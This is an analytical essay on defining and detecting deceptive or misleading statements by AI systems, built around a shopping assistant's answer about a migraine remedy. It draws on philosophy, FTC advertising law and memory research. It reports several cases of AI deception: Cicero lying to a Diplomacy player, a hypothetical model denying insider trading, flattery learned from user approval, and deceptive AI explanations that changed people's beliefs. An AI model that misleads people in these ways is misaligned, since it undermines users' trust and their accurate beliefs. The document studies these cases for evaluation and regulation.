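The assistant's answer raised the probability the shopper gave to the remedy working from 0.30 to 0.65. Suppose she would put it at 0.05 if she had read the trial and everything else public about the remedy. The answer moved her from 0.25 away from this benchmark to 0.60 away, so it was deceptive about the question she asked. We can reach this verdict without deciding what the sentence implied, what the assistant intended, or whether the remedy works.

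A statement can also fail by pushing someone too far in the right direction. If her semi-ideal credence were 0.40, an answer that raised her actual credence from 0.30 to 0.65 would leave her further from 0.40 than she began.

Subtraction is enough for a yes-or-no question. For questions with more possible answers, Tarsney suggests a standard measure such as Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average extra surprise, in units called nats, that a person should expect if she relies on one set of probabilities when another set is correct. If *q* is the semi-ideal credence and *p* the actual one, the divergence from the semi-ideal belief is:

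D(*q* ‖ *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

- Before the answer: 0.05 ln(0.05/0.30) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.70) ≈ 0.20 nats
- After the answer: 0.05 ln(0.05/0.65) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.35) ≈ 0.82 nats

Both measures lead to the same verdict here, but they can differ. If a shopper's semi-ideal credence was 0.05 and a statement moved her actual credence from 0.10 to 0.01, the plain distance would shrink from 0.05 to 0.04, but the divergence would grow from about 0.02 to 0.04 nats. Divergence increases steeply as someone approaches a certainty that the evidence does not support. Anyone who turned the definition into a rule would have to choose a measure, because the verdict in close cases would depend on it.

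The semi-ideal benchmark also helps with a puzzle about defining deception in terms of probabilities. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* presents the puzzle using a model of signalling in which a signal's meaning is just how it changes the receiver's probabilities. Suppose someone says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times in five and at a tree the fifth time. She could be lying a fifth of the time, or her word "dog" could simply mean "probably a dog, possibly a tree". The same puzzle applies to "clinically studied". If shops regularly used the phrase for remedies that had failed their trials, experienced shoppers would stop taking it as good news. On Tarsney's approach, an evaluator would compare what shoppers believe after reading the phrase with what they would believe if they had seen the evidence, without needing to settle what the phrase means in that market.

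### Definitions that require a false belief

Other definitions also concern the listener's beliefs but compare them with the truth. The 2023 survey *AI Deception*, by Park and colleagues, defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. One of its examples is Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. After a ten-minute outage, a human player asked Cicero where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The lie may have helped Cicero win by making the other player trust it more.

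Park and colleagues argue that their definition applies under most views of what AI is. If a language model only plays roles, as some researchers think, it can still play deceptive ones. If it merely predicts the next word, as others think, an observer can still tell whether its predictions leave people with true or false beliefs.

Ward and colleagues (2023) stay closer to the traditional account of human deception. As Tarsney reports, they define deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. They formalize this using structural causal games, which model how agents' decisions affect one another and the outcome. Tarsney objects that the definition attributes beliefs and intentions to AI. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) offers a less demanding reading for algorithms, in which an agent accepts a proposition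 if it acts as though the proposition were true. An algorithm then deceives someone when it gets her to accept a falsehood that the algorithm does not act on. It can do this by omission or with a technically true statement.

Tarsney's other objection to both definitions is that a third party has to judge whether the listener's belief is false. If the migraine remedy works and the trial was too small to detect the effect, the shopper's higher credence would be closer to the truth, so the answer would not have given her a false belief. On Tarsney's definition the answer would still be deceptive, because it moved her away from what the public evidence supports. His verdict seems better here, because the shopper was lucky and the assistant's answer gave her no good reason for her confidence.

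However, his benchmark does worse when the important evidence is secret. Suppose the manufacturer has unpublished data linking the remedy to liver damage, and its assistant tells a worried customer, "No published study has linked it to liver damage." The sentence is true, so it passes a literal-content standard. It may also pass Tarsney's, because the public record would have reassured the customer too. But she now believes something false, and the statement could count as deceptive under either of the other definitions if the required pattern or intention was present. This is a serious gap, because companies often know more about their products than the public does. The benchmark could include any information held by the system or its operator, but outside evaluators would then need access to the company's files.

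### Helpful falsehoods and misread truths

Suppose the assistant had told the shopper, "A clinical trial proved that it doesn't work." This is false, because one trial that finds no benefit isn't proof. But if the answer lowered her credence from 0.30 to 0.08, it moved her much closer to 0.05, so it passes on the question of whether the remedy works. Teachers rely on the same effect when they tell a child who thinks the Earth is flat that it is a perfect sphere.

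Tarsney can reply that his definition always applies to a particular question. The assistant's answer is deceptive about whether a trial has proved that the remedy doesn't work, but not about whether the remedy works. Most false statements that people believe will likewise be deceptive about whatever they literally assert. But the definition includes no rule for choosing which questions count. If a statement had to pass on every question, almost nothing would, since even the accurate reply that the only trial found no benefit could mislead some shoppers about the trial's size. If only the listener's own question counted, the helpful falsehood would pass.

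The vaccine example raises the same problem. A system might hide the side effects from someone who, if she knew everything, would still conclude that vaccines are generally safe. It has then moved her towards a belief she would endorse on that general question. Tarsney accepts this focus on where listeners end up. He criticises an account of manipulation by Kenton and colleagues (2021) for asking, among other things, whether the speaker bypassed the listener's rational deliberation, because people can sensibly take a trustworthy adviser's word without deliberating. This is a fair point about advice, but it means that his definition stops a system from choosing people's conclusions for them and still leaves some room for it to deceive them as they reach those conclusions.

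A true statement can mislead a listener because of his prejudice. Suppose a man asks an AI assistant about the designer of a local bridge, and it correctly tells him that the chief engineer was a woman. He thinks women make bad engineers, so he becomes less confident that the bridge is safe. If the inspection records would have reassured him, the answer has moved him away from the belief he would endorse if he saw them. The answer is therefore deceptive about the bridge's safety, although nobody would call the assistant dishonest.

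Tarsney's definition covers only statements that *tend* to have such an effect, which helps only if the man's prejudice is uncommon among the people who ask. The result is even stranger for someone more prejudiced, because semi-ideal conditions do not require good reasoning. A man whom no inspection record could reassure would endorse his low opinion of the bridge even under those conditions. The same answer would then pass, because it would move him towards a belief he would endorse.

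A conspiracy theorist who can be talked out of his theory would probably also give it up after seeing all the evidence, because the public record includes the arguments that a persuasive statement would use. This is a good reply to the worry that talking him out of it would be deceptive if he would still endorse the theory after seeing that evidence. The people who would be convinced only by the statement would mostly be those who respond to charm or flattery rather than to the argument, and in those cases it isn't absurd to accuse the speaker of manipulation.

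### Honesty or educational effect

These cases suggest that the standard measures how well a statement educates its listeners, not how honest it is. A truthful teacher could fail it by explaining things badly, and a liar could pass if the lies happened to improve people's beliefs. Honesty, as people ordinarily use the word, depends more on how a speaker's words relate to her beliefs and intentions.

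Tarsney could accept most of this. He is proposing a standard for regulating AI, and he says it should include behaviour that people would not ordinarily call deceptive in a human. He groups deception and manipulation under the term "misleadingness", which is a better name than "deception" for what he describes. An out-of-date map is misleading without being dishonest, and a driver has good reason to want a better one. But "deceptive" is also an accusation, and a company called deceptive because of its customers' prejudices could reasonably complain.

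The best reply is to combine Tarsney's standard with a ban on falsehoods, so that a statement fails if it is negligently false or tends to mislead. Tarsney calls avoiding negligent falsehoods desirable and an appropriate training objective, although he does not think it is enough. Under the combined standard, the assistant could not claim that a trial had proved the remedy useless, however much this improved the shopper's beliefs, and evaluators would not first have to settle which questions count. Teachers would lose little, since "the Earth is roughly a sphere" works about as well as the false version.

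The ban can't make the bridge answer pass, because an extra condition can only make more statements fail. An evaluator could record that the answer misled the man but not blame the assistant, and the remedy could be to show him the inspection records. The standard could instead make an exception for inferences the listener is responsible for, but then it would no longer depend only on what listeners come to believe.

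Another way to go beyond literal truth is to start from what people are entitled to expect. *Book Chapter*, an announcement by the research group MINT of a forthcoming chapter by N. G. Laskowski, describes a theory of AI honesty based on vindicating human expectations. The theory also draws on the "ideal observer" tradition in ethics, which is related to the theories that inspired Tarsney. A view like this could presumably treat the bridge answer as honest, since the man asked for a name and got the right one.

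### Mistakes and strategies

A more recent objection is that Tarsney's definition does not separate deception from error. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, gives the example of Mary, who tells John on a Monday that it is Tuesday. He laughs at her, but believes her when she shows him her phone, which has the wrong date. Her statement moves John away from what he would believe if he had the relevant information, but she has made an honest mistake.

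Thormann thinks the same happens with AI. In his example, a language model has learned from internet forums the false claim that there is a seahorse emoji. When a user asks about the emoji, the model answers that it exists and links to one of the forum posts. The answer is deceptive on Tarsney's definition, even if the model represents the claim as true in the same way it represents Paris as the capital of France. Hallucinations (false details a model makes up) are also deceptive on this definition if people believe them, as is flattery that a model has learned simply because users reward agreement.

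Thormann acknowledges that Tarsney was defining deceptive statements, not deception itself. He argues that researchers also need a definition of strategic deception, and he builds one from simplified versions of belief and desire that he calls g-beliefs and g-desires. These states work together to produce behaviour that tends to bring about what the system g-desires if its g-beliefs are true. Even a thermostat has them, though only about temperature. A system strategically deceives someone if it causes her to believe something false while g-believing the opposite, and does so because it g-desires her to have the false belief and g-believes that its behaviour will produce it. The migraine answer would qualify only if the assistant had g-believed the remedy was useless and chosen its words to make the shopper think otherwise.

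*A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (Dung, 2025) offers a less demanding definition, under which a system is capable of deception if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Thormann argues that this definition also counts too many errors as deception, since Mary had the goal of not being laughed at.

Whether a system deceives strategically or misleads by accident matters for predicting danger. Thormann argues that a system capable of strategic deception would probably track each listener's beliefs and adapt to them, and so would succeed more often than one that misleads by accident. This is plausible, and it fits Tarsney's own remark that a system that intends to deceive might do so more widely. But the shopper is equally misled either way, so a rule meant to protect her can apply before anyone has worked out what the assistant represented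 internally.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) makes a related criticism of the definition by Park and colleagues. He considers the definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse to show why a model behaved as it did. He imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the system will trade and not admit it. This looks like deceit, but nothing in the system selects the false report because of its effect on anyone.

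Shkolnikov's test compares two falsehoods. A model that made a trade can protect its gains by denying it, whereas a model that made no trade gains nothing by falsely confessing to one. If the model prefers only the profitable falsehood, that is some evidence that the advantage of misleading people influenced its choice. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, he found deceptive-looking behaviour that arose without the proposed mechanism. He also found direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer.

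An evaluator could adapt this test to the shopping assistant by asking it about remedies that had failed their trials, some sold by the shop and some not. If the assistant left out the bad results only for the shop's own products, that would suggest sales had influenced its answers. The comparison would help a developer find the cause, but the answers would already count as misleading under Tarsney's definition.

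### Measuring beliefs and adding context

The most direct way to apply Tarsney's standard would be to test many people on a wide range of questions. Researchers would record what people believed at the start, what they believed after reading an AI system's output, and what they endorsed in conditions as close to semi-ideal as achievable. Tarsney concedes that this is not remotely realistic at scale. Testing a single model would take at least thousands of hours of human work, and companies can cheaply produce customised variants that would each need their own test. Some later research uses a score called belief misalignment, which compares listeners' beliefs with the truth, so researchers don't have to find out what each person would endorse.

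Another possibility is to use a benchmark that already involves informed reflection. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* introduces DeliberationBench, which judges AI influence against deliberative polls. These polls survey people's opinions before and after they study balanced information and discuss it with one another. This comes fairly close to semi-ideal conditions, although participants do not see all the public information. The Cosmos Institute warns against simply rewarding models for leaving users' views unchanged, because a model might then keep people from changing their minds when they wanted to. This kind of benchmark is better suited to questions of public policy than to questions about the merits of a particular migraine remedy.

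Tarsney's solution is to build "defensive systems", AI systems that detect misleading output from other AIs and add context to it. The shopper might see the assistant's answer with a note that the only published trial found no benefit. Developers could train a defensive system by rewarding it when its notes led people to the beliefs they would have reached through sustained inquiry. This would still require expensive experiments with human listeners, but only about once for each generation of AI. He thinks language models already have some of the necessary skill, and cites work by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which models found flaws in summaries that people had written to be misleading.

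Defensive systems could also flag models or companies that repeatedly mislead people. To make this easier, Tarsney suggests that AI-generated content be labeled with the exact model that produced it and come with the prompt and the full, unedited output. A campaign then could not secretly instruct a model to mislead voters, or quote a reliable model selectively. He calls the overall approach "minimal paternalism" because it responds to misleading speech with more speech instead of banning it.

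The notes would also be AI-generated, so they could mislead people too. A note that mentioned the failed trial but not how small it was might make the shopper too sceptical. Tarsney requires defensive systems to be factually accurate, which depends on solving hallucinations. He would support making the notes compulsory only with very strong assurances that the training was politically neutral, for example because the human feedback came from a random sample of the population. He also thinks it would be safer to attach notes to all AI-generated content than to let governments or large companies choose which content to criticise.

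Tarsney expects defensive systems to have an advantage even over more capable deceivers, because it is generally easier to lead people towards the beliefs they would hold on reflection than away from them. An honest system can present the evidence and let people think, while a deceiver may depend on people not seeing it and has to keep its false claims consistent. But experimental evidence suggests that this advantage is not automatic. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (MIT Media Lab, 2025), which describes the same randomised trial, reports that deceptive explanations can also make people believe false information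 more than they would without AI. This comparison does not show what would happen if a defensive system answered a deceptive one, so Tarsney could still be right about that case. Developers would need to test such a defence on people before relying on it.

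## The middle position: what a reasonable listener would foreseeably infer

Tarsney's standard, even with a ban on negligent falsehoods added, still counts an answer as misleading when a prejudiced man hears an engineer's name and loses confidence in a safe bridge. The middle position keeps the ban but replaces the test of what listeners actually come to believe. It has two parts:

1. A statement must not be a negligent falsehood.
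2. A statement must not convey anything false that the speaker should have foreseen a reasonable listener inferring.

The bridge answer is honest under this rule, because no reasonable listener would infer from an engineer's sex that a bridge is unsafe. The rule counts as misleading the statement by the manufacturer's assistant that no published study has found a link to liver damage, when the company has secret data on such damage. A worried customer would reasonably infer that the company knows of no evidence of a link, and the company should have foreseen that.

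Like the literal standard, this is an external test, so an evaluator can apply it without examining the system's intentions or any particular customer's beliefs. The relevant inferences are those of a reasonable listener. Evaluators can judge what a system "should have foreseen" much as they would judge negligence for falsehoods, by considering what AI systems of the time could have predicted about their readers rather than what this system did predict. Evans and colleagues suggested using a group of benchmark systems to score accuracy, and evaluators could ask a similar group what an ordinary shopper would conclude from the answer about the remedy. This standard would still leave more room for dispute than the literal one, because evaluators would need to agree on what the answer implied before they could check whether the implication was true.

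### Deception in American advertising law

American advertising law contains the most developed version of this position. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a letter to Congress from which two of the Commissioners dissented, drew three elements out of decades of cases:

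- There must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
- The FTC considers it from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- It must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

Under the first element, the FTC does not have to show that the advertisement deceived anyone. Before 1983, it had to show even less. According to a textbook chapter, *Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission*, a "capacity to deceive" was enough, and one appeals court had described the public that the law protects as including "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous".

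Under the second element, sellers are not liable for outlandish misreadings, and when an advertisement targets a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would read it. But a reading can be reasonable without being the most common one. If an advertisement conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC added in a footnote that misleading "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is enough.

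That footnote matters for the migraine case, where a wary shopper might notice that the assistant had left out the trial's result. The average credence rose from 0.30 to 0.65, but the shoppers may not all have responded alike. If half stayed at 0.30 and the other half became certain that the remedy works, the average would still be 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. The wary half's caution would not excuse the shop unless the other half had been unreasonable.

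The FTC judges what an advertisement conveys by its *net impression*, the overall message consumers are likely to take from it. One court described this as viewing "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". The label on Listerine mouthwash put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" just before a phrase about colds and sore throats. The FTC found the two together conveyed that Listerine could prevent or cure colds, which neither phrase stated. An evaluator could apply the same approach to Tarsney's news channel, whose crime reports mislead only when someone watches many of them.

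A correction counts only if it changes the net impression. Fine print may not be enough to correct a false headline, because reasonable consumers may read only the headline. A seller who uses deception to get a customer's attention may also have broken the law, even if the customer learns the truth before buying. This standard is stricter than one that relies on users to correct misleading answers by asking follow-up questions.

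The FTC's treatment of omissions partly answers the complaint that nobody can say when a speaker has disclosed enough. An omission is deceptive when consumers needed the information to correct an impression the seller created, not merely when they would have benefited from knowing it. So the shopping assistant would not have to list better-tested remedies or recommend a doctor, but once it mentioned the study, it would have to give the disappointing result. Saying nothing about the study might not be entirely safe either, since the FTC holds that offering a product for sale implies it is fit for its purpose.

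The FTC also treats most objective advertising claims as implying that the advertiser has grounds for them. By that standard, if the assistant's answer implied that the remedy works, it would be deceptive without good evidence, even if the remedy does work and a small trial missed the effect.

The two-part rule has no materiality requirement. In the law, that requirement limits deception to misleading statements that could change a purchase or other conduct, and the FTC presumes that claims about health or about whether a product works are material. A general rule for AI honesty might leave materiality out, since people can reasonably object to a false impression about history that will never affect what they buy. But evaluators with limited time would probably want a similar requirement.

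The 1983 statement also does not separately require that the seller should have foreseen the misreading. This usually makes little difference, because a seller can generally foresee what is likely to mislead a reasonable customer. The requirement might matter more for an AI system, which can produce a misleading sentence that no one at the company has read.

### How the FTC proved an implied claim about cheese

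In the 1980s, Kraft was losing sales to cheaper imitation cheese slices, so it advertised that each Kraft Singles slice was made with five ounces of milk. In one ad, a mother explains that imitation slices use hardly any milk but Kraft "has five ounces per slice", and adds, "So her little bones get calcium they need to grow." Kraft did use five ounces of milk per slice, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium, and most imitation slices contained roughly as much calcium as Singles.

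The FTC accused Kraft of falsely implying that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk and more calcium than most imitation slices. Kraft conceded that both claims would be false if it had made them, so the dispute was about what the advertisements conveyed.

The Commissioners based their answer mainly on the advertisements themselves. They found the first claim in four features of the mother's advertisement: the word "has", the repetition of "five ounces", the word "so" linking milk to calcium, and a picture of milk filling a glass to a five-ounce mark. They found the second in the explicit comparison with imitation slices, reinforced by a picture of a nearly empty glass. But they did not find the second claim in another advertisement, set at a school photograph, which never mentioned imitation slices. The administrative judge who first heard the case had found it there, so trained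 readers applying the same test to the same advertisement disagreed.

Kraft appealed, arguing that the FTC should need evidence from consumers before finding any implied claim. It said the Commissioners were lawyers who already knew from the complaint which claims to look for, and that advertisers could not predict which claims they would find. Kraft also pointed to private lawsuits over false advertising, in which courts generally require such evidence.

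Writing for a federal appeals court in *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Flaum (1992) placed implied claims on a continuum from the obvious to the barely discernible. He held that the FTC may rely on its own reasoned analysis when a claim is "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement". When the Commissioners cannot tell with confidence what an advertisement conveys, they usually look for outside evidence, and the most convincing kind is a survey of what consumers thought after reading it. Kraft argued that its statements were literally true, but Flaum replied that the average consumer is unlikely to know that processing removes calcium.

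The surveys show why both sides wanted to control how such evidence was used. Kraft commissioned one after the advertisements ran, and only an insignificant percentage of respondents detected the alleged claims. The FTC concluded that some of Kraft's evidence came from unsound methods. On materiality, the FTC cited a survey in which 71% of respondents called calcium an extremely or very important reason for buying Singles. Kraft cited another in which only 1.7% said they would stop buying them if they learned about the lost calcium. The two questions were different, and the court let the FTC rely on the survey it had cited.

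Flaum nevertheless thought there was a compelling policy argument for normally requiring outside evidence. Judge Manion agreed with the result but worried that the FTC could avoid surveys simply by declaring a claim obvious. He feared that advertisers would respond by saying little or nothing about their products. This is a version of the fair-notice argument for a literal standard, and it has some force. But Kraft had warning. Before the campaign began, ABC had asked it to substantiate the milk and calcium claims, and its own advertising agency had advised it to do so. A consumer group later warned that the advertisements might be deceptive, and an executive recommended leaving the wording alone because sales were growing. The FTC used these warnings as evidence that the claims were material and the violation deliberate, but they are also good evidence of what Kraft should have foreseen.

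Kraft could have complied without staying silent about calcium. Flaum suggested that it could say each slice had as much calcium as 3.5 ounces of milk, which is 70% of five ounces.

An evaluator could approach the migraine answer in the same way. The shopper asked whether the remedy relieves migraine, and the reply put "clinically studied" next to "migraine relief". The implied claim seems reasonably clear, but a survey could check it. Suppose 45 of 100 shoppers who read the answer say it told them the remedy works, compared with 10 of 100 who read only "We sell this remedy". That difference of 35 in 100 would be strong evidence that the answer implies the remedy works. Surveys suited Kraft's campaign because millions of people saw the same few advertisements over two and a half years. If an assistant words each reply differently, evaluators would have to rely more on their own reading, or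 on surveys of a sample of replies.

### The FTC's 2026 proposal on AI

In July 2026 the FTC proposed applying its deception test to AI outputs, though to address a different problem. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warned that a company may deceive consumers if it steers its system's output contrary to their reasonable expectations, even if the company is trying to comply with a state law such as Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC was carrying out an executive order from President Trump to describe how federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The FTC voted 2–0 for the proposal and invited comments until July 31 (FTC, 2026).

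Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* notes that the statement is not a rule, so it creates no new legal obligations by itself. It still changes the FTC's emphasis. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency's earlier work on AI was largely about companies' claims about what their systems could do.

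Under the proposal, a company that offers an AI system for answering questions implies that the system is meant to answer them accurately, and hidden steering makes that implication false. The same reasoning could apply to a shop that presents an AI assistant as a neutral adviser after training it to increase sales. The shop could disclose this to customers, but Frankfurt Kurnit reports that the proposal would require the disclosure to be more visible and persistent the further the system departed from what users expect.

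The migraine answer probably does not need a new policy, because it is a seller's statement about a product and the 1983 test does not depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the words.

### Commitment and Barber's account of dishonesty

Philosophers have reached similar positions by asking what a speaker has to answer for. On commitment accounts, a speaker who commits herself to a claim becomes responsible for justifying it if challenged. Emanuel Viebahn uses this idea to distinguish lying from misleading. A liar commits herself to something she believes is false, while someone who merely misleads avoids that commitment.

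A speaker can commit herself to more than her words literally state. In one of Barber's examples, a job candidate tells the appointment committee, "I never realised Mr H was fired for selling commercially sensitive information." Mr H is a rival candidate who was never fired. Barber does not count this as a lie, because it is true that she never realised it. But if the committee asked how she knew about the firing, she could hardly reply that she had never claimed he was fired, so on a commitment account she has plausibly lied.

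The shopping assistant is in a better position, because if the shopper asked how it knew that the remedy works, it could consistently reply that it had said only that someone had studied the remedy. On Viebahn's account, then, the assistant seems to have avoided committing itself to the false claim. A commitment account supports the middle position only if it also holds speakers responsible for what a reasonable listener would take them to be vouching for. Whether ordinary people hold speakers to implied claims in this way is partly an experimental question.

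Barber offers a broader notion, defining dishonesty as expressing something one knows to be untrue, whether by saying it or by implying it. This covers lies and many misleading statements, but not every attempt to deceive. Suppose someone wants her neighbour to believe that there are foxes about. She could say that she saw one, remark that she "never realised we have foxes", or secretly scatter the neighbour's rubbish over his lawn. All three are attempts to deceive him, but only the first two are dishonest in Barber's sense, because secretly scattering the rubbish doesn't communicate anything.

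He draws this boundary using the speaker's intentions. Some acts, such as asking the time or dropping a hint, are possible only if the speaker intends the audience to recognise what she is doing. Others, such as kicking something, don't require that intention. Expressing a claim is an act of the first kind that can be true or false. The foxes remark qualifies because the speaker wants the neighbour to recognise that she is suggesting something, though not that the suggestion is false. The rubbish doesn't qualify because she doesn't want him to realise that anyone is telling him anything.

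Barber thinks dishonesty is a distinctive wrong because it abuses the practice of communication, which works only if people generally expect honesty. He argues that implying a falsehood is no better than stating it, even though the speaker can deny it later. He compares two shoplifters, one who disables the security tags and one who puts things in his bag and plans to feign absent-mindedness if caught. The second has an excuse ready, but the theft is just as wrong. This is a good argument against giving a speaker credit for careful wording. It does not defeat the separate argument, which Barber accepts, that implied claims are harder for a tribunal to identify.

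Barber's notion agrees with the reasonable-listener standard about the prejudiced man and the bridge. In his parallel case, a woman wants to keep a man away from a party and knows he thinks all philosophers are obnoxious, so she truthfully tells him that the host is a charming philosopher. She is trying to deceive him, but she is not being dishonest, because she has not expressed the view that the host is obnoxious.

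The two approaches differ when the speaker's intentions are unknown or absent. Someone who tells a friend that a party's host is extremely wealthy may suggest that the party will be lavish, but probably not that the host has a diversified investment portfolio, even though wealthy people often do. For Barber, the difference is that she intended to communicate only the first claim, and he openly assumes that there are facts about such intentions. That assumption is disputed for language models. Under the middle position, the difference would instead depend on what a reasonable guest would infer from a remark about a party. The result is the same here, but this standard could also fault an assistant that copied "clinically studied" from a label without intending anything. Calling that dishonesty stretches the word, and "misleading through negligence" might be more accurate.

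### Anthropic's and OpenAI's honesty rules

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, makes honesty part of being "broadly ethical". Being broadly ethical generally takes priority over being helpful to the businesses and people who use Claude, so a shop's wish for more sales would not normally justify misleading its customers. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude must never try to create a false impression, including through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implicature. The rule depends on whether the model tries to create the impression. This is close to Barber's notion, but wider, since it also covers deceptive actions.

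OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, includes a rule called "Do not lie". In the 2025 versions, the rule tells the model not to mislead users by making intentionally untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. The first kind of violation requires both a false statement and intent. The second resembles the FTC's treatment of material omissions, except that the withholding has to be deliberate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that "Be honest" is a good value but "not a complete decision procedure", so the Model Spec also has to settle conflicts between rules. For example, the model should be polite but not tell white lies that could amount to sycophancy. Truthfulness is a default that only explicit instructions can override.

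Neither rule depends on the impression the answer creates. If the shopping assistant internally represented the trial's result and chose its words to hide it, the answer would break both rules. If the assistant only repeated the manufacturer's phrase, the answer might break neither, but it would probably still fail the reasonable-listener standard.

This is a sensible way to write instructions for a model, which can try not to mislead people but cannot guarantee what they will conclude. It is less useful to an outsider who has only a transcript. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to clear rules, while acknowledging that judgement adapts better to new situations but makes violations harder to identify. OpenAI wants a reader to be able to tell clearly whether an answer follows its rules, except in some marginal cases. To judge a true but misleading answer, that reader would probably have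 to start with what a reasonable user would infer, and treat an obvious false implication as evidence that the model was trying to mislead. The FTC reasons in the opposite direction, presuming that a reading is reasonable if the seller intended to convey it.

### Whether "reasonable" hides a value judgement

A critic can object that "reasonable" reflects a decision about which listeners deserve protection, even though it sounds like a fact about them. The FTC's history supports this objection. American law once protected credulous consumers, but in 1983 a majority of Commissioners adopted a statement that protects consumers who act reasonably. Even if a survey shows that 35 of 100 shoppers drew a false conclusion, someone still has to decide whether it was reasonable for them to draw it.

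The argument over the 2026 proposal shows how much can depend on that decision. The FTC thinks a company could deceive consumers by altering its system's output to comply with a state law. The privacy group EPIC (2026) applies the same deception standard and concludes that companies are more likely to deceive consumers by *failing* to comply with state AI laws. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) objects that the FTC misunderstands both how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means for those systems. A survey of users' expectations might narrow this disagreement, but the two sides also differ over which expectations the law should protect. Such disputes make Evans and colleagues' worry about political capture more pressing.

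Defenders of the middle position can accept that "reasonable" involves a value judgement and reply that the other standards do too. Under the literal-content standard, someone has to decide when a statement is *unacceptably* likely to be false, and under Tarsney's, which information is relevant and which questions count. An evaluator who calls an inference unreasonable at least has to give a reason that other people can dispute. Evidence can also settle part of the question. The FTC takes consumers' preferences as given when it assesses materiality, so it did not have to decide whether parents were right to care so much about calcium.

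This reply works well for the migraine answer, because few people would call a shopper foolish for taking a direct reply to her question as an answer to it. It works less well for political subjects, where people disagree about what a fair-minded listener would assume. A regulator could reasonably apply the second part of the rule to product claims, where it can draw on decades of decided cases, and be much more cautious about applying it to what an AI system implies about politics.

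## Do people remember implied claims as if they had been stated?

A week after asking about her migraines, the shopper might tell a friend that the shop's assistant said the remedy works. The transcript would show that the assistant said only that it "has been clinically studied for migraine relief". An evaluator applying a literal-content standard would pass that answer but would have failed the one the shopper remembers. If people often make this substitution, the distinction between stating and implying matters much more to evaluators than to the listeners they are trying to protect. Psychologists have studied whether people do this since the 1970s, mostly with advertisements, and their results are the main evidence against relying on literal content alone.

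Harris, in *Cognitive Psychology and Applied Linguistics*, explains why we should expect such substitutions. People interpret speech using what they already know, and they store the interpretation rather than the exact words. Many people who hear "The prisoner was able to escape from jail" later remember hearing that he escaped. He probably did, but he may have stayed because he didn't know he had the chance. Harris points out that inferences like this are usually useful and necessary for understanding language. They cause trouble only when it matters whether the speaker stated something or the listener inferred it.

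### Sentences and testimony

In the basic experiment, from 1977, participants studied sentences such as "The safe-cracker put the match to the fuse" and later tried to recall them from cues. They recalled 19% of the sentences correctly. In 26% of their responses, they gave the pragmatic implication instead, such as that the safe-cracker *lit* the fuse.

Maraver, Lapa and colleagues (2021), in *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences*, ran a similar task with 60 sentences in Portuguese and 120 participants. Each sentence appeared on a screen for 4.5 seconds. The researchers told one group to memorise the sentences and gave them a sum to do after each one to prevent rehearsal. After five minutes of spotting differences between pictures, the group filled in gaps such as "The karate champion ____ the cinder block". The missing word was "hit", but people often write "broke".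 This group gave the original wording or a synonym for 20% of the sentences and the implication for 49%. A second group, told only to pay attention, did about as badly.

A third group imagined each scene and did better, with 41% correct answers and 36% implications. However, they had five free seconds after each sentence, while the others did sums. In a second experiment, Maraver and colleagues also gave sums to some of the people imagining the scenes. Among those who did sums, imagining the scenes reduced implications only from 48% to 44%, a much smaller benefit. Thinking harder about a sentence probably helps people remember what it said, but they still make many errors.

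Maraver and colleagues point out that a speaker can consistently say "The karate champion hit the cinder block, but did not break it". The speaker can cancel the implication that the block broke, as in the migraine case, so the sentences in these experiments have the feature that matters for the dispute about honesty, even though they were not written to deceive anyone.

Whether a witness stated something or only implied it can matter in court. In a 1975 experiment, participants listened to an excerpt of mock courtroom testimony. Half heard a witness say "I rang the burglar alarm", and the other half heard "I ran up to the burglar alarm". They then rated the statement that he had rung the alarm as true, false, or indeterminate. For those who heard the second version, "indeterminate" was correct. The researchers specifically warned half of the participants not to treat implied information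 as fact. Half responded immediately, and half responded two days later. Participants generally remembered implications as definite fact, just as they did assertions, even after the warning.

This result raises a problem for the reasoning in Bronston's case. Chief Justice Burger expected a trained lawyer to notice when an answer had not addressed the question, and the judges who reviewed the conviction had a written record of every word. Jurors listening to a witness have neither the training nor the record. A witness who wanted to mislead them might do nearly as well by implying something false as by stating it, and he would be safe from a perjury charge.

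### Advertisements

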